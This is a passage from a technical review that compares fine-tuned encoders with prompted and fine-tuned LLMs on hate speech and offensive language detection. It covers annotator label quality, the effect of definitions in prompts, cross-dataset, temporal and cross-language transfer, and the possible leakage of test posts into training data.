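Moving a detector's threshold changes how many posts it flags but not how it ranks them, and two detectors can rank posts differently because they use different definitions of harm. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts, and its annotators marked 200 as hateful. Half of those 200 attack a country's government rather than its people. An LLM that applied the United Nations' definition of hate speech perfectly would not flag those 100 posts. Measured against the annotators' labels, it would have 100% precision, 50% recall and an F1 of 0.67. A BERT model trained on the same labels might have an F1 of 0.85 and look far better, but much of its lead would come from having learned to count attacks on governments as hateful, as the annotators did.

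### What training does with annotators' mistakes

Fine-tuning works from labels alone, so the written definition reaches the model only as far as the annotators followed it. Suppose the training data contain many similar posts, such as jokes about lazy Norlanders, and annotators marked a share s of them harmful. If the encoder can't tell these posts apart, it gives them all the same score p. The average cross-entropy loss on them is

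L(p) = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

and it is lowest where its slope is zero:

−s/p + (1 − s)/(1 − p) = 0, so p = s

The score therefore converges to the share of such posts that the annotators marked harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the encoder flags all of these jokes if more than half are labeled harmful, and none otherwise.

Scattered mistakes mostly cancel out under this rule. If annotators meant to mark every such joke as harmful but mislabelled one in five, s is 0.8 and the encoder still flags them all. Labelling more posts doesn't correct a habit the annotators share. If most of them thought jokes about Norlanders were harmless, s might be 0.2, and the encoder would flag none of the jokes even if the team labelled ten times as many posts. The calculation assumes plenty of examples of each kind. With only a few hundred posts and repeated passes through them, a large model can also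 memorise individual wrong labels.

A zero-shot LLM is given no examples of the annotators' labels. When it scores below a fine-tuned model, F1 does not separate mistakes that would be errors by any standard from those that reflect a definition of harm that differs from the annotators'.

### Seventeen tasks without definitions

For *From Specialization to Generalization*, published in August 2026, researchers in Munich merged 36 English datasets of harmful text into a collection of about 650,000 examples and used it to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an openly available LLM. They compared the tuned model with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5 given only instructions, and with the best published result for each of 17 tasks. Most of those published results came from encoders, and several came from combining the predictions of more than one model.

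The table gives the averages and eight of the tasks. The scores for these eight are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, instructions only | Best published system | Qwen3 tuned on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not (OffensEval) | 89.7 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Misogynous or not (AMI) | 70.9 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Hateful or offensive, or neither (HASOC) | 72.7 | 79.5 | 76.7 |
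| Sexist or not (EDOS) | 73.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 |
| Hateful to women or immigrants, or not (HatEval) | 66.8 | 70.8 | 56.8 |
| Hateful, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 40.8 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Four types of sexism (EDOS) | 41.9 | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| Finer types of sexism (EDOS) | 41.0 | 56.1 | 51.8 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 55.3 | 68.5 | 70.3 |

The average understates how well GPT-5-mini classifies text, because two of the 17 tasks are not text classification. One is rewriting toxic sentences politely and the other is picking out the toxic words in a text, and GPT-5-mini did badly on both. On the other 15 tasks it averaged 58.6, compared with 68.0 for the published systems and 71.0 for the tuned Qwen3.

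The remaining gap varies widely by task. On the five yes-or-no tasks at the top of the table, GPT-5-mini averaged 74.6, about six points below the published systems and four below the tuned Qwen3. It tied with the best published BERT on misogyny, but trailed by around 30 points on HateXplain and the four types of sexism.

Each dataset's creators chose and defined those finer categories themselves. EDOS, for example, separates "derogation" from "animosity". The prompts in this study named the categories but didn't define them, because many of the original guidelines were unavailable, so GPT-5-mini had to infer the boundaries between them. The tuned model was trained on thousands of examples that showed those boundaries. HateXplain uses more familiar terms but poses the same problem. Its annotators disagreed most over whether a text was "hateful" or "offensive".

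Training on one dataset could teach the model another's categories. The AMI dataset sorts misogyny into types that include "discredit" and "dominance", whose definitions resemble those of derogation and animosity in EDOS. A Qwen3 model trained only on AMI scored 64.3 on the task that included these types. The model trained on all the datasets scored 73.4 and confused the two types less often.

The Munich researchers say their zero-shot scores come from an unoptimised prompt, and they ran GPT-5-mini only at its default reasoning setting. The score of 55.3 is therefore a fair estimate of how well a small 2025 model does when the prompt names a category without defining it, but not of how well the same model could do with the annotators' guidelines. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

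### When "targeted" means two things

To test how much of the tuned model's skill was general, the researchers trained nine more copies of Qwen3, each without the training data of one test dataset. Each copy was still trained on a lot of harmful text, but on none of that dataset's own labels. The first two rows below are averages of the published scores, and the third is from a single task.

| | Qwen3, no training | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all datasets |
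|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Five yes-or-no tasks | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Targeted? Aggressive? (HatEval) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |

Training on other datasets raised scores by six points on average, and adding the target dataset's own examples raised them by another 14. On the five yes-or-no tasks, the two gains were about equal, at six and five points. A model apparently learns most of what "offensive" or "misogynous" means from any large dataset, but it has to learn the finer categories from the target dataset itself.

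The 14 points are best read as an upper limit on what the definition contributed, because a dataset's own examples also teach the model which topics and slang to expect and how common each label is.

HatEval's guidelines count a hateful tweet as targeted only if it attacks an individual, while HASOC and other datasets also count attacks on groups. About half of HatEval's training tweets are labeled "targeted", compared with 85% in HASOC and 88% in OffensEval. A model trained on the other datasets learned their broader definition and scored 29.3 on HatEval, below a model with no training. Training with HatEval's own examples raised the score to 80.0. (Each score averages results on the "targeted" label and on a second label for whether the tweet is aggressive.) GPT-5-mini scored 35.0. Adding a sentence to its prompt to say that "targeted" means aimed at one person might have closed part of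 the gap, but the researchers didn't try it.

Among the five yes-or-no tasks in the first table, the tuned model also did worst on HatEval, scoring ten points below GPT-5-mini. HatEval is the hate speech collection that Bauer and colleagues used, and its test tweets differ from its training tweets. Learning from examples which posts count as harmful is an advantage only while new posts resemble those examples.

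### Extreme speech in India

For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues had fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collect 20,297 posts and messages and sort them into three kinds. Derogatory speech is uncivil but doesn't usually warrant removal. Exclusionary speech calls for or implies shutting out a vulnerable group. Dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm. The collection has no harmless texts, so the labels only distinguish degrees of harm.

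The definition of dangerous speech has five conditions, and a passage should meet all of them. Only the first, a call for harm, is normally visible in the text. The others concern the speaker's influence, the audience's grievances, the target group's history and the reach of the medium. An LLM given this definition word for word would still lack the information to judge those four.

Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, used the Indian part, which contains 4,933 passages after they removed duplicates. They used 3,156 of these for fine-tuning and 987 for testing. The table gives F1 for each kind of speech. The last row repeats scores that Maronikolakis and colleagues had published for mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT.

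| | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 71.5 | 36.6 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 67.7 | 31.1 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 75.7 | 56.2 | 83.1 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 49.4 | 75.6 | 65.6 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned (2022 result) | 93.1 | 4.1 | 73.6 | 56.9 |

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 by 23 points on the same 987 passages, which is sound evidence that local labels help. Even the smallest Llama model, when fine-tuned, beat untuned GPT-4o by 13 points. The comparison with mBERT is much weaker evidence.

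The test sets differ. Maronikolakis and colleagues split their data 80:10:10 and tested on about 500 Indian passages, a count that includes any duplicates. Mahajan and Rangaswamy made their own split and didn't train an encoder on it.

The scores don't measure the same thing either. Maronikolakis and colleagues label theirs F1, but their results for India include a program that calls every passage derogatory, and it scores 100 on derogatory speech. Only 44% of the Indian passages are derogatory, so that program's F1 would be 0.61 (2 × 0.44 / 1.44), while its recall would be 100%. The scores in the last row therefore behave like recall, and their average isn't a macro-F1. If the test passages had the same mix of labels as the whole Indian collection, recalls of 93%, 4% and 74% would give mBERT a macro-F1 between about 0.49 and 0.55, roughly level with untuned GPT-4o and well below the tuned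 GPT-4o-mini.

mBERT's near-total failure on exclusionary speech also looks less like a fixed weakness of encoders once its other results are taken into account. On the development set, a second held-out tenth of the same data, it found 45.5% of the exclusionary passages instead of 4.1%. Each set held about 140 such passages, so chance can't explain the difference, and Maronikolakis and colleagues don't explain it. When they trained an English BERT on the English-language Indian passages alone, it found 69% of the exclusionary ones in the test set.

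Fact-checkers often disagreed on these labels. Maronikolakis and colleagues had one fact-checker label passages that another had collected, without seeing the original label. In India the two agreed on 39.6% of passages (a kappa of 0.11, barely above chance) and on only 5.3% of the dangerous ones. The tuned GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of 83 on dangerous speech, so it matched the original labels far better than the second Indian fact-checker did.

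The model can't have judged danger better than the fact-checkers, since their labels were its only standard of danger. It more likely learned individual annotators' habits. Four people supplied the Indian passages, each from their own sources, and a random split puts every person's passages in both the training and the test data. If one of them mostly collected posts about a particular conflict and usually labelled them dangerous, the model could score well by recognising the subject. Nobody has tested this, though keeping one annotator's passages entirely for testing would do so.

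Mahajan and Rangaswamy also found that asking an untuned model to justify its answer before giving a label improved the results, but training a model on justifications as well as labels gave worse results than training on labels alone. They suggest that including justifications in training spread the loss over all their words, so less of the training went into getting the label right.

### One model, five groups of annotators

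Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, tested the effect of label quality by keeping the model and the comments the same and changing only the annotators. They used 494 German-language comments from two Swiss newspapers, including some that moderators had hidden or deleted. Three experts set the standard by labelling each comment as hate speech, as toxic speech that doesn't attack a group, or as neither. They initially agreed on nearly 80% of the comments and discussed the rest until they reached consensus.

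Five other groups labelled the same comments: three trained research assistants, 107 activists from a women's rights organisation, 24 volunteers in a citizen science project, and paid crowdworkers from two companies, Prolific (53 people) and Appen (17). At least three people from each group read every comment, and the majority decided the group's label. Umansky and colleagues then fine-tuned the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini separately on each group's labels, using the same 100 or 250 comments every time.

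The table shows how well the models tuned on 250 comments separated harmful comments (hateful or toxic) from harmless ones. Alpha measures agreement within a group, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Labels used for tuning | Alpha | False alarms (of 256) | Misses (of 238) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, annotators' instructions as prompt | – | 106 | 12 | 0.79 |
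| None, same prompt as the tuned models | – | 144 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Research assistants | 0.51 | 40 | 39 | 0.83 |
| Prolific crowdworkers | 0.39 | 38 | 65 | 0.77 |
| Citizen scientists | 0.34 | 63 | 51 | 0.77 |
| Activists | 0.46 | 18 | 105 | 0.68 |
| Appen crowdworkers | 0.08 | 60 | 85 | 0.68 |

Untuned GPT-4o-mini flagged far too much text as hate speech by the experts' standard. Tuning it on any group's labels reduced false alarms but made it miss more hate speech. Only the research assistants' labels gave a better F1 than the best untuned result, because only they removed many false alarms while lowering recall modestly. Umansky and colleagues conclude that tuning helps when the annotators recognise hate speech better than the untuned model does, and may hurt performance otherwise.

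The activists' and the Appen workers' labels hurt the model in different ways. The Appen workers agreed with one another so little that even their majority labels were close to noise. The activists agreed among themselves nearly as well as the research assistants did. But they called fewer comments harmful than the experts did and were usually right about those, so their labels had the highest precision and the lowest recall of any group. The model tuned on their labels was similarly cautious, with 18 false alarms and 105 misses. Judged only by agreement within each group, the usual check on label quality, the activists would have been the second-best choice.

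Training on more labeled comments moved each model closer to where its own annotators drew the line on harm, so bad labels made the results worse. When the training set grew from 100 to 250 comments, misses rose from 48 to 85 for the Appen model and from 92 to 105 for the activist model, but fell from 58 to 39 for the research assistants' model.

The Prolific workers' labels had an even plainer effect. These workers hardly ever used the "toxic speech" category. After tuning on a few hundred examples they had labelled, GPT-4o-mini never used it in 494 comments, although its prompt still defined the category and listed it as a possible answer. Of the 94 comments that the experts had called toxic, it labelled 65 as hate speech and 29 as neither toxic nor hate speech. Before tuning, with the same prompt, it had labelled 78 of the 94 as toxic.

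The tuned models' scores are inflated because the test included comments they had trained on. The counts for every model add up to all 494 comments, including the 100 or 250 used to tune it. A model could do well on those just by memorising the research assistants' labels, which had an F1 of 0.84 against the experts' labels. The gain of four points over the best untuned result may therefore shrink on new comments. Memorisation also accounts for part of the damage from poor labels, but that damage still shows how readily a large model adopts its annotators' mistakes.

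### What better prompts gained

If part of the gap between fine-tuned models and zero-shot GPT-4 comes from disagreement over definitions, putting the annotators' definition in the prompt should close that part. The evidence so far shows that adding a definition often changes a model's labels but less often brings them closer to the annotators' labels.

Umansky and colleagues compared three prompts for untuned GPT-4o-mini on their Swiss comments. Two are in the table above, and the third included a short version of the United Nations' definition. The third prompt cut false alarms from 106 to 62 but raised misses from 12 to 58, so F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.75. All three prompts described hate speech in similar terms, and none came close to the balance between false alarms and misses that 250 good labels produced.

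The supplement lists a recall of 0.40 for the prompt later used in tuning, because that row alone counts the answer "toxic speech" as harmless. Counting that answer as harmful, as the rows for the other models do, gives a recall of 0.97 and the figures in the table. Changing the definition therefore moved recall between 0.76 and 0.97, a smaller range than the published one.

The most systematic tests of longer instructions cover a related set of problems. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. The tasks were to recognise extremely partisan news, fake news, the political leaning of articles, and harmful tweets. "Harmful" here means tweets about COVID-19 that might spread misinformation, not hate speech,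 so the study is more informative about method than about detecting hatred. The researchers prompted three openly available LLMs, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and fine-tuned the same models and several encoders.

Fine-tuning beat prompting for these LLMs in 28 of 33 comparisons. Among the fine-tuned models, encoders scored highest on six of the ten datasets and LLMs on the other four. Encoders did best on partisan news and harmful tweets, while LLMs did best on fake news and political leaning, which depend more on knowledge of the world.

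Maggini and colleagues tried prompts at three levels of detail. A general prompt named the task. A specific prompt added a definition from a political scientist. A codebook, written with the same specialist, added rules, typical features of style and worked examples, including borderline cases. These are some of the effects on weighted F1:

| Task and model | General prompt | With a definition |
|---|---|---|
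| Partisan news, Llama | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Partisan news, Mistral | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Harmful tweets in Bulgarian, Llama | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Harmful tweets in English, Llama | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Adding definitions raised some scores but slightly lowered most of those on political leaning. On Spanish fake news, adding one cut Qwen's F1 by 0.275. Maggini and colleagues suspect that the expert's definition didn't match the one Qwen had been using. The dataset's labels were presumably closer to Qwen's definition, and even a good definition raises the score only if it resembles the one behind the labels.

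Prompting with the codebook worked best on three of the ten datasets. It improved nearly every result on harmful tweets but worsened results on political leaning. On full-length partisan articles, it raised the best prompted score to 0.81, compared with 0.87 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

The harmful-tweet scores mean little without a baseline. Only about 3% of the Bulgarian test tweets were harmful, so a program that flagged nothing would have a weighted F1 of about 0.96. Mistral with the codebook scored 0.86, and only one fine-tuned model, a small encoder called ModernBERT, beat the baseline, by about a point. In English, where 16% of the test tweets were harmful, flagging nothing would score about 0.77. Llama with a definition only matched that baseline, the best prompted model reached 0.83 with examples, and the larger RoBERTa reached 0.92. The English results are therefore good evidence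 for fine-tuning, but little can be concluded from the Bulgarian results.

Small models may be bad at following long definitions. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* tested three LLMs with 2 to 3 billion parameters on HateCheck, giving them no definition, the definition that HateCheck's makers wrote, or a structured list of criteria. Explicit definitions didn't reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse. But GPT-4, a far larger model, also missed more extremist tweets when Dong and colleagues gave it their labellers' criteria.

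A perfect prompt could also fail for another reason, which a stronger model wouldn't fix. A prompt can contain only what someone has written down, and annotators depart from written instructions, as Perspective's annotators did with Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and the Prolific workers did with an entire category. An LLM that followed the instructions exactly would disagree with such labels and score lower. Examples in the prompt can show the model some of how annotators label in practice, as they may have done for GPT-3.5 in Bauer and colleagues' test.

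Whether a classifier should copy its annotators depends on what the labels are for. A newspaper whose trained moderators have labelled thousands of comments probably wants a detector that repeats their decisions, including those that no guideline mentions. A platform enforcing a written policy, with labels bought cheaply from crowdworkers, may be better served by an LLM that disagrees with them. To find out which case applies, a team can take the posts on which the model and the labels differ, mix in some on which they agree, and have specialists judge them all without seeing the label or the model's output. Weber and colleagues' relabelling of German newspaper comments covered only those on which the model and the labels differed.

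None of these studies compared an encoder trained on a dataset's labels with a leading LLM of 2026 that had been given the annotators' full guidelines, so nobody has yet measured how much of the gap a good prompt can close for current models.

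## Posts from new platforms, ideologies and languages

A platform will probably still be using an encoder a year after training it, perhaps on a second site or in a second language. The encoder's accuracy usually drops on these new posts, even if the definition of harm hasn't changed. A zero-shot LLM has no labelled training set that new posts could differ from, but its accuracy also varies with their source, age and language.

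### What an encoder learns along with the labels

Fine-tuning strengthens whatever separates harmful from harmless posts in the training data, including features that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose a team collects posts from a forum where people often abuse Norlanders. Half the posts are harmful, and the word "Norlander" appears in 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post containing the word is harmful are

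odds = (share harmful / share harmless) × P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless) = 1 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

That is a probability of 86%. On a Norland football forum, perhaps 5% of posts are harmful, and half of the harmless ones mention Norlanders. If "Norlanders" is as common in harmful posts as it was on the first forum, the odds that a post containing it is harmful are 0.053 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.063, a probability of 6%. An encoder trained on the first forum would still treat the word as strong evidence of harm.

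The first factor in the formula is the class proportions and the second is the vocabulary, and both change from one platform to another. An encoder processes whole sentences, so a single word rarely has this much influence, but topics and styles of insult can mislead it in the same way. That may be why BERT, when trained on one of Dong and colleagues' two keyword sets and tested on the other, did little or no better than a classifier that flags everything.

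### The drop from one dataset to the next

Researchers measure how well a model handles unfamiliar posts by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that BERT lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-F1 in one such experiment with four datasets. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports a usual drop of 20 to 40 points across several studies and kinds of model.

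In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) ran a larger version of this experiment. They converted the labels in 13 collections of English tweets to yes or no, then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and two encoders specialised for Twitter on single collections and on all 13 pooled. The table shows RoBERTa's macro-F1 (0 to 100) after training on AYR (a small collection about sexism and racism), on a sample of the pool the same size as AYR, and on the whole pool.

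| Test tweets | Trained on AYR (1,147 tweets) | Sample of the pool (1,146) | Whole pool (58,213) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AYR | 86.3 | 74.3 | 87.0 |
| HSHP, the collection that AYR extends | 55.6 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| HateXplain | 50.1 | 48.9 | 73.8 |
| Prejudice against East Asians | 17.5 | 53.2 | 66.6 |
| Average of 12 collections | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| New tweets from 2022 | 53.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 |

RoBERTa's score fell 31 points from AYR to HSHP. The two collections cover the same subjects, but 24% of the tweets in AYR are hateful, compared with 78% in HSHP. On prejudice against East Asians, where 97% of the test tweets are hateful, RoBERTa scored 17.5, while labeling every tweet hateful would have scored 49.

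Training on the pooled collections raised the average, but that average does not measure transfer, because the pool contains training tweets from all 12 collections. Only the last row uses outside tweets, which Antypas and Camacho-Collados gathered from days marking women's rights and opposition to homophobia. On those tweets, all four encoders did better when trained on the small sample of the pool than on the whole pool. The new set covers only two occasions, so this result may not hold more widely, but it is a reason to doubt that adding more old labelled tweets will prepare an encoder for new ones.

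Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effects of a new dataset and a new language. They trained a multilingual BERT on English tweets, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.795. On a second dataset it scored 0.431 in English, 0.366 in French and 0.254 in Arabic. They attribute the 0.364 drop in English to the change of dataset, and the further drops of 0.065 in French and 0.177 in Arabic to language.

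The subtraction wrongly assumes that the three parts of the second dataset are equally hard. About 88% of the English posts are offensive, compared with 80% of the French and 73% of the Arabic. Flagging every post would score 0.47 in English, 0.44 in French and 0.42 in Arabic, and the model scored lower in all three. Its Arabic score is close to the 0.21 for flagging nothing, which suggests that it missed most offensive posts. The experiment shows that the model failed completely to transfer, but not how much of the failure is due to language.

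Further training on labelled posts from the new source recovers much of the lost performance. After training on 500 posts from the second dataset, the model scored 0.61 in French and 0.68 in Arabic. But its score on the original English tweets fell from 0.795 to 0.53 after the French training and to 0.66 after the Arabic training, because the new training overwrote part of the old. When Ren and colleagues kept the original tweets in the training data, the loss was only three to four points. A moderation team that adds a language should therefore keep its old labelled posts and train on both.

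### Encoders and LLMs on the same five datasets

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) gave encoders and LLMs the same cross-dataset tests. They trained each model on one of three datasets: Measuring Hate Speech (about 39,600 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter), HateXplain, or posts from Stormfront. They then tested it on all three, plus the HateCheck suite and ETHOS, a small set of social media comments.

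They measure performance by AUC, also called AUROC, which here is the probability that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it doesn't include any loss from a threshold that no longer fits, so it understates the total drop in performance.

The LLMs include Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both released in early 2025. Girón and colleagues used each one zero-shot, fine-tuned, and with a checklist. For the checklist, the LLM answers ten questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group, dehumanises anyone, calls for violence or merely quotes someone else. A decision tree, trained on the dataset's labels, turns the ten answers into a verdict. In the table, "other" is the average over the four datasets that the model did not train on. The zero-shot row covers the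 same datasets, although the zero-shot model was not trained on any of them.

| | Measuring Hate Speech: same | Other | HateXplain: same | Other | Stormfront: same | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.845 | 0.665 |
| RoBERTa | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.873 | 0.709 | 0.890 | 0.751 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 0.913 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.864 | 0.950 | 0.862 |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.658 | 0.934 | 0.809 |
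| Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.830 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.863 |
| Mistral 24B, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.625 | 0.803 | 0.815 | 0.756 |

BERT and RoBERTa came within about five points of the fine-tuned LLMs on Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain, but lost 13 to 18 points on other data, while Gemma lost only two to nine. Larger models did not always hold up this well. Mistral, fine-tuned on HateXplain, fell to 0.658, and on HateCheck it scored 0.524, hardly better than chance. The same model reached 0.965 on HateCheck after training on Measuring Hate Speech, the broadest of the three datasets. A varied training set seems to matter at least as much as a large model.

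The checklist transferred well because the tree's only inputs are ten yes-or-no answers, so it can't learn which words or topics went with the labels on one forum. Girón and colleagues also report each model's score on other datasets as a percentage of its score on the dataset it was trained on, and by that measure the checklist usually beats fine-tuning. This percentage is inflated for any system with a low original score, so the absolute scores are a better guide, and on those the fine-tuned LLMs often match or beat the checklist. The percentage is also meaningless for DeBERTa, another encoder, which had an AUC of 0.149 when trained and tested on HateXplain and 194% of that elsewhere. An AUC that far below chance means the model ranked posts mostly backwards, probably because of an error in training or scoring.

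Zero-shot Mistral had a higher average score than BERT and RoBERTa on datasets they had not been trained on, whichever dataset they were trained on. Most of that lead came from HateCheck, a set of short invented sentences, on which Mistral scored 0.877 and RoBERTa between 0.568 and 0.725. Without HateCheck, RoBERTa averaged 0.762 to Mistral's 0.758 when trained on Measuring Hate Speech, and 0.760 to 0.715 when trained on Stormfront. It fell behind only when trained on HateXplain, at 0.756 to 0.778. On real posts, then, zero-shot Mistral did not clearly outperform RoBERTa trained on a different dataset.

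That comparison may be unfair to zero-shot LLMs. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) transferred BERT between HateXplain, HatEval and the Davidson tweet collection, and got a mean AUC of 0.672 over six transfers. Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, prompted with two fixed examples, averaged 0.874. It scored 0.877 on HateXplain, while the similar Llama model in Girón and colleagues' zero-shot test scored 0.562.

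Several differences in set-up could explain such a gap. Shubeli and colleagues dropped the posts that most annotators had called offensive, which removes the hardest category, and averaged the model's scores over ten wordings of the question. They also read the probabilities of the two answers directly, whereas Girón and colleagues had the model write a justification first. A model that has just argued for "yes" will give "yes" a probability near 1, so its scores bunch at the two ends. With only two possible scores, recall R and false-alarm rate F determine the AUC:

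AUC = (1 + R − F) / 2

A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 50% would get an AUC of 0.65, even if a finer score could have ranked the posts much better. This may also explain part of the checklist's gains over zero-shot prompting, because the tree gives graded scores.

Shubeli and colleagues also measured how much BERT improved with labelled posts from the new dataset. Its mean AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.765 with 200 randomly chosen posts, to 0.852 with 1,000, and to 0.891 with 2,000, which was higher than LLaMA-3's.

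Antypas and Camacho-Collados compared encoders of roughly the same size in 2023. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger models transferred better between datasets of implicit hate. The best of them, NV-Embed, is an LLM adapted to turn texts into vectors, as an encoder does. Training only a classification layer on top of it, instead of fine-tuning the whole model, lowered scores by less than two points on the dataset used for training but by up to seven on others. Part of the apparent weakness of fine-tuning therefore came from using small models trained on narrow data.

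### Words and proportions that change over time

An LLM learns its vocabulary from text written before a cutoff date, so its training data doesn't include slurs coined later. It may also interpret a word in its old sense after people have started using it differently. For example, "gammon" meant ham before British people also began using it as a political insult.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts, while its F1 for harmless posts stayed at 0.74. Di Bonaventura and colleagues think models in general rely too much on older meanings of words.

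A change in the mix of posts explains most of GPT-4o's decline. One of the weakest models, FLAN-T5-small, found no hateful posts in any year. If it flagged nothing at all, its F1 for harmless posts depends only on the share of hateful ones:

F1 for harmless posts = 2(1 − π) / (2 − π)

That F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so the hateful share π must have fallen from about 50% to about 29%. GPT-4o's two scores for 2017 imply a recall of about 81% and a false-alarm rate of about 31%. With those rates, its F1 on the 2022 posts would have been about 0.64, slightly above its actual 0.60. OpenAI's training data for GPT-4o ran to October 2023, so none of these posts contained slang newer than that data.

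In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 Reddit sentences and replaced one word in each with a term that emerged between 2020 and 2023, keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o classified 9.4% of the sentences differently after the change, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, 14.9%. For four versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on hate speech, the figure was between 3.5% and 6.5%. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the new words, since LLMs sometimes classify identical text differently. Consistent classifications can also be wrong, and GPT-4o had a higher macro-F1 (0.66) than any of the four RoBERTa versions (0.54 to 0.65).

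### Languages with less training text

LLM makers train their models mostly on English text, so a zero-shot model could do worse in languages with less training data, even when the posts are old. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Ability to Detect Hate Speech in Turkish Tweets*, Dehghan and Yanikoglu (2024) compared a Turkish BERT, fine-tuned on 5,924 tweets about immigrants and refugees, with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. They tested both on 1,480 tweets, 361 of them hateful. The last row is for a program that flags nothing.

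| | Found (of 361) | False alarms (of 1,119) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish BERT, fine-tuned | 208 | 110 | 82.2% | 74.9 |
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 121 | 192 | 70.8% | 58.5 |
| text-davinci-003, seven examples | 209 | 354 | 65.8% | 60.2 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 75.6% | 43.1 |

The OpenAI model was less accurate than a classifier that flags nothing, both with and without examples. With seven examples, it found as many hateful tweets as BERT but produced more than three times as many false positives. Dehghan and Yanikoglu's counts show that false positives rose from 192 to 354 when the examples were added, although they write that the examples helped the model avoid false positives.

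This is strong evidence that BERT outperforms a 2022 model on these tweets, but weak evidence about Turkish, because the study has no matching English test and the annotators' standard was unusual. One of the seven examples demands that Turkey deport every asylum seeker and be cleansed of them. It is labeled "no", although the dataset counts calls for exclusion as a form of hate speech, and an LLM fluent in Turkish could easily disagree with that label.

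Testing one model on similar sentences in several languages better isolates the effect of language. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) did this for 11 languages. Dehghan and Yanikoglu report that ChatGPT's macro-F1 ranged from 89.2 in English to 67.3 in Hindi. ChatGPT usually caught hateful sentences in every language, but its false alarms varied far more. Its accuracy on harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement ranged from 34% in one language to 100% in another.

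In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) tested somewhat newer, openly available LLMs, including Llama, Aya and Qwen models, in eight languages other than English. Fine-tuned encoders did better on most of the real-world datasets, while the prompted LLMs did better on artificial test sentences. Each language often needed its own style of prompt, so a prompt that works in English may work poorly in other languages.

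More recent commercial models have narrowed the language gap, at least on tasks other than hate speech detection. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned encoders with nine zero-shot LLMs on texts in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. The models had to identify the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, the topic of speeches and news articles, and the genre of web pages.

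GPT-5's macro-F1 was two points lower in the South Slavic languages than in English on parliamentary sentiment and five points lower on parliamentary topics. GPT-4o's was four and eight points lower. GPT-5's average rank among ten models over all 14 test sets was 2.3, compared with 2.4 for GPT-4o and 3.2 for the encoders. The encoders were closer on the South Slavic sets alone (2.8, against 2.5 for both GPT models) and did clearly better than the GPT models on genre. These results make it less likely that poor comprehension alone explains why GPT-4.1 missed 42% of the toxic Balkan comments in Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic's test. But parliamentary speech is much more formal than abuse on TikTok, so a model that understands it may still miss the meaning of the abuse.

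### Test posts the model may already have read

Public benchmarks can leak into an LLM's training data, and a model that has memorised the labels would score higher zero-shot than it would on new posts. Bauer and colleagues suspected this had happened with GPT-4 and HatEval but couldn't check.

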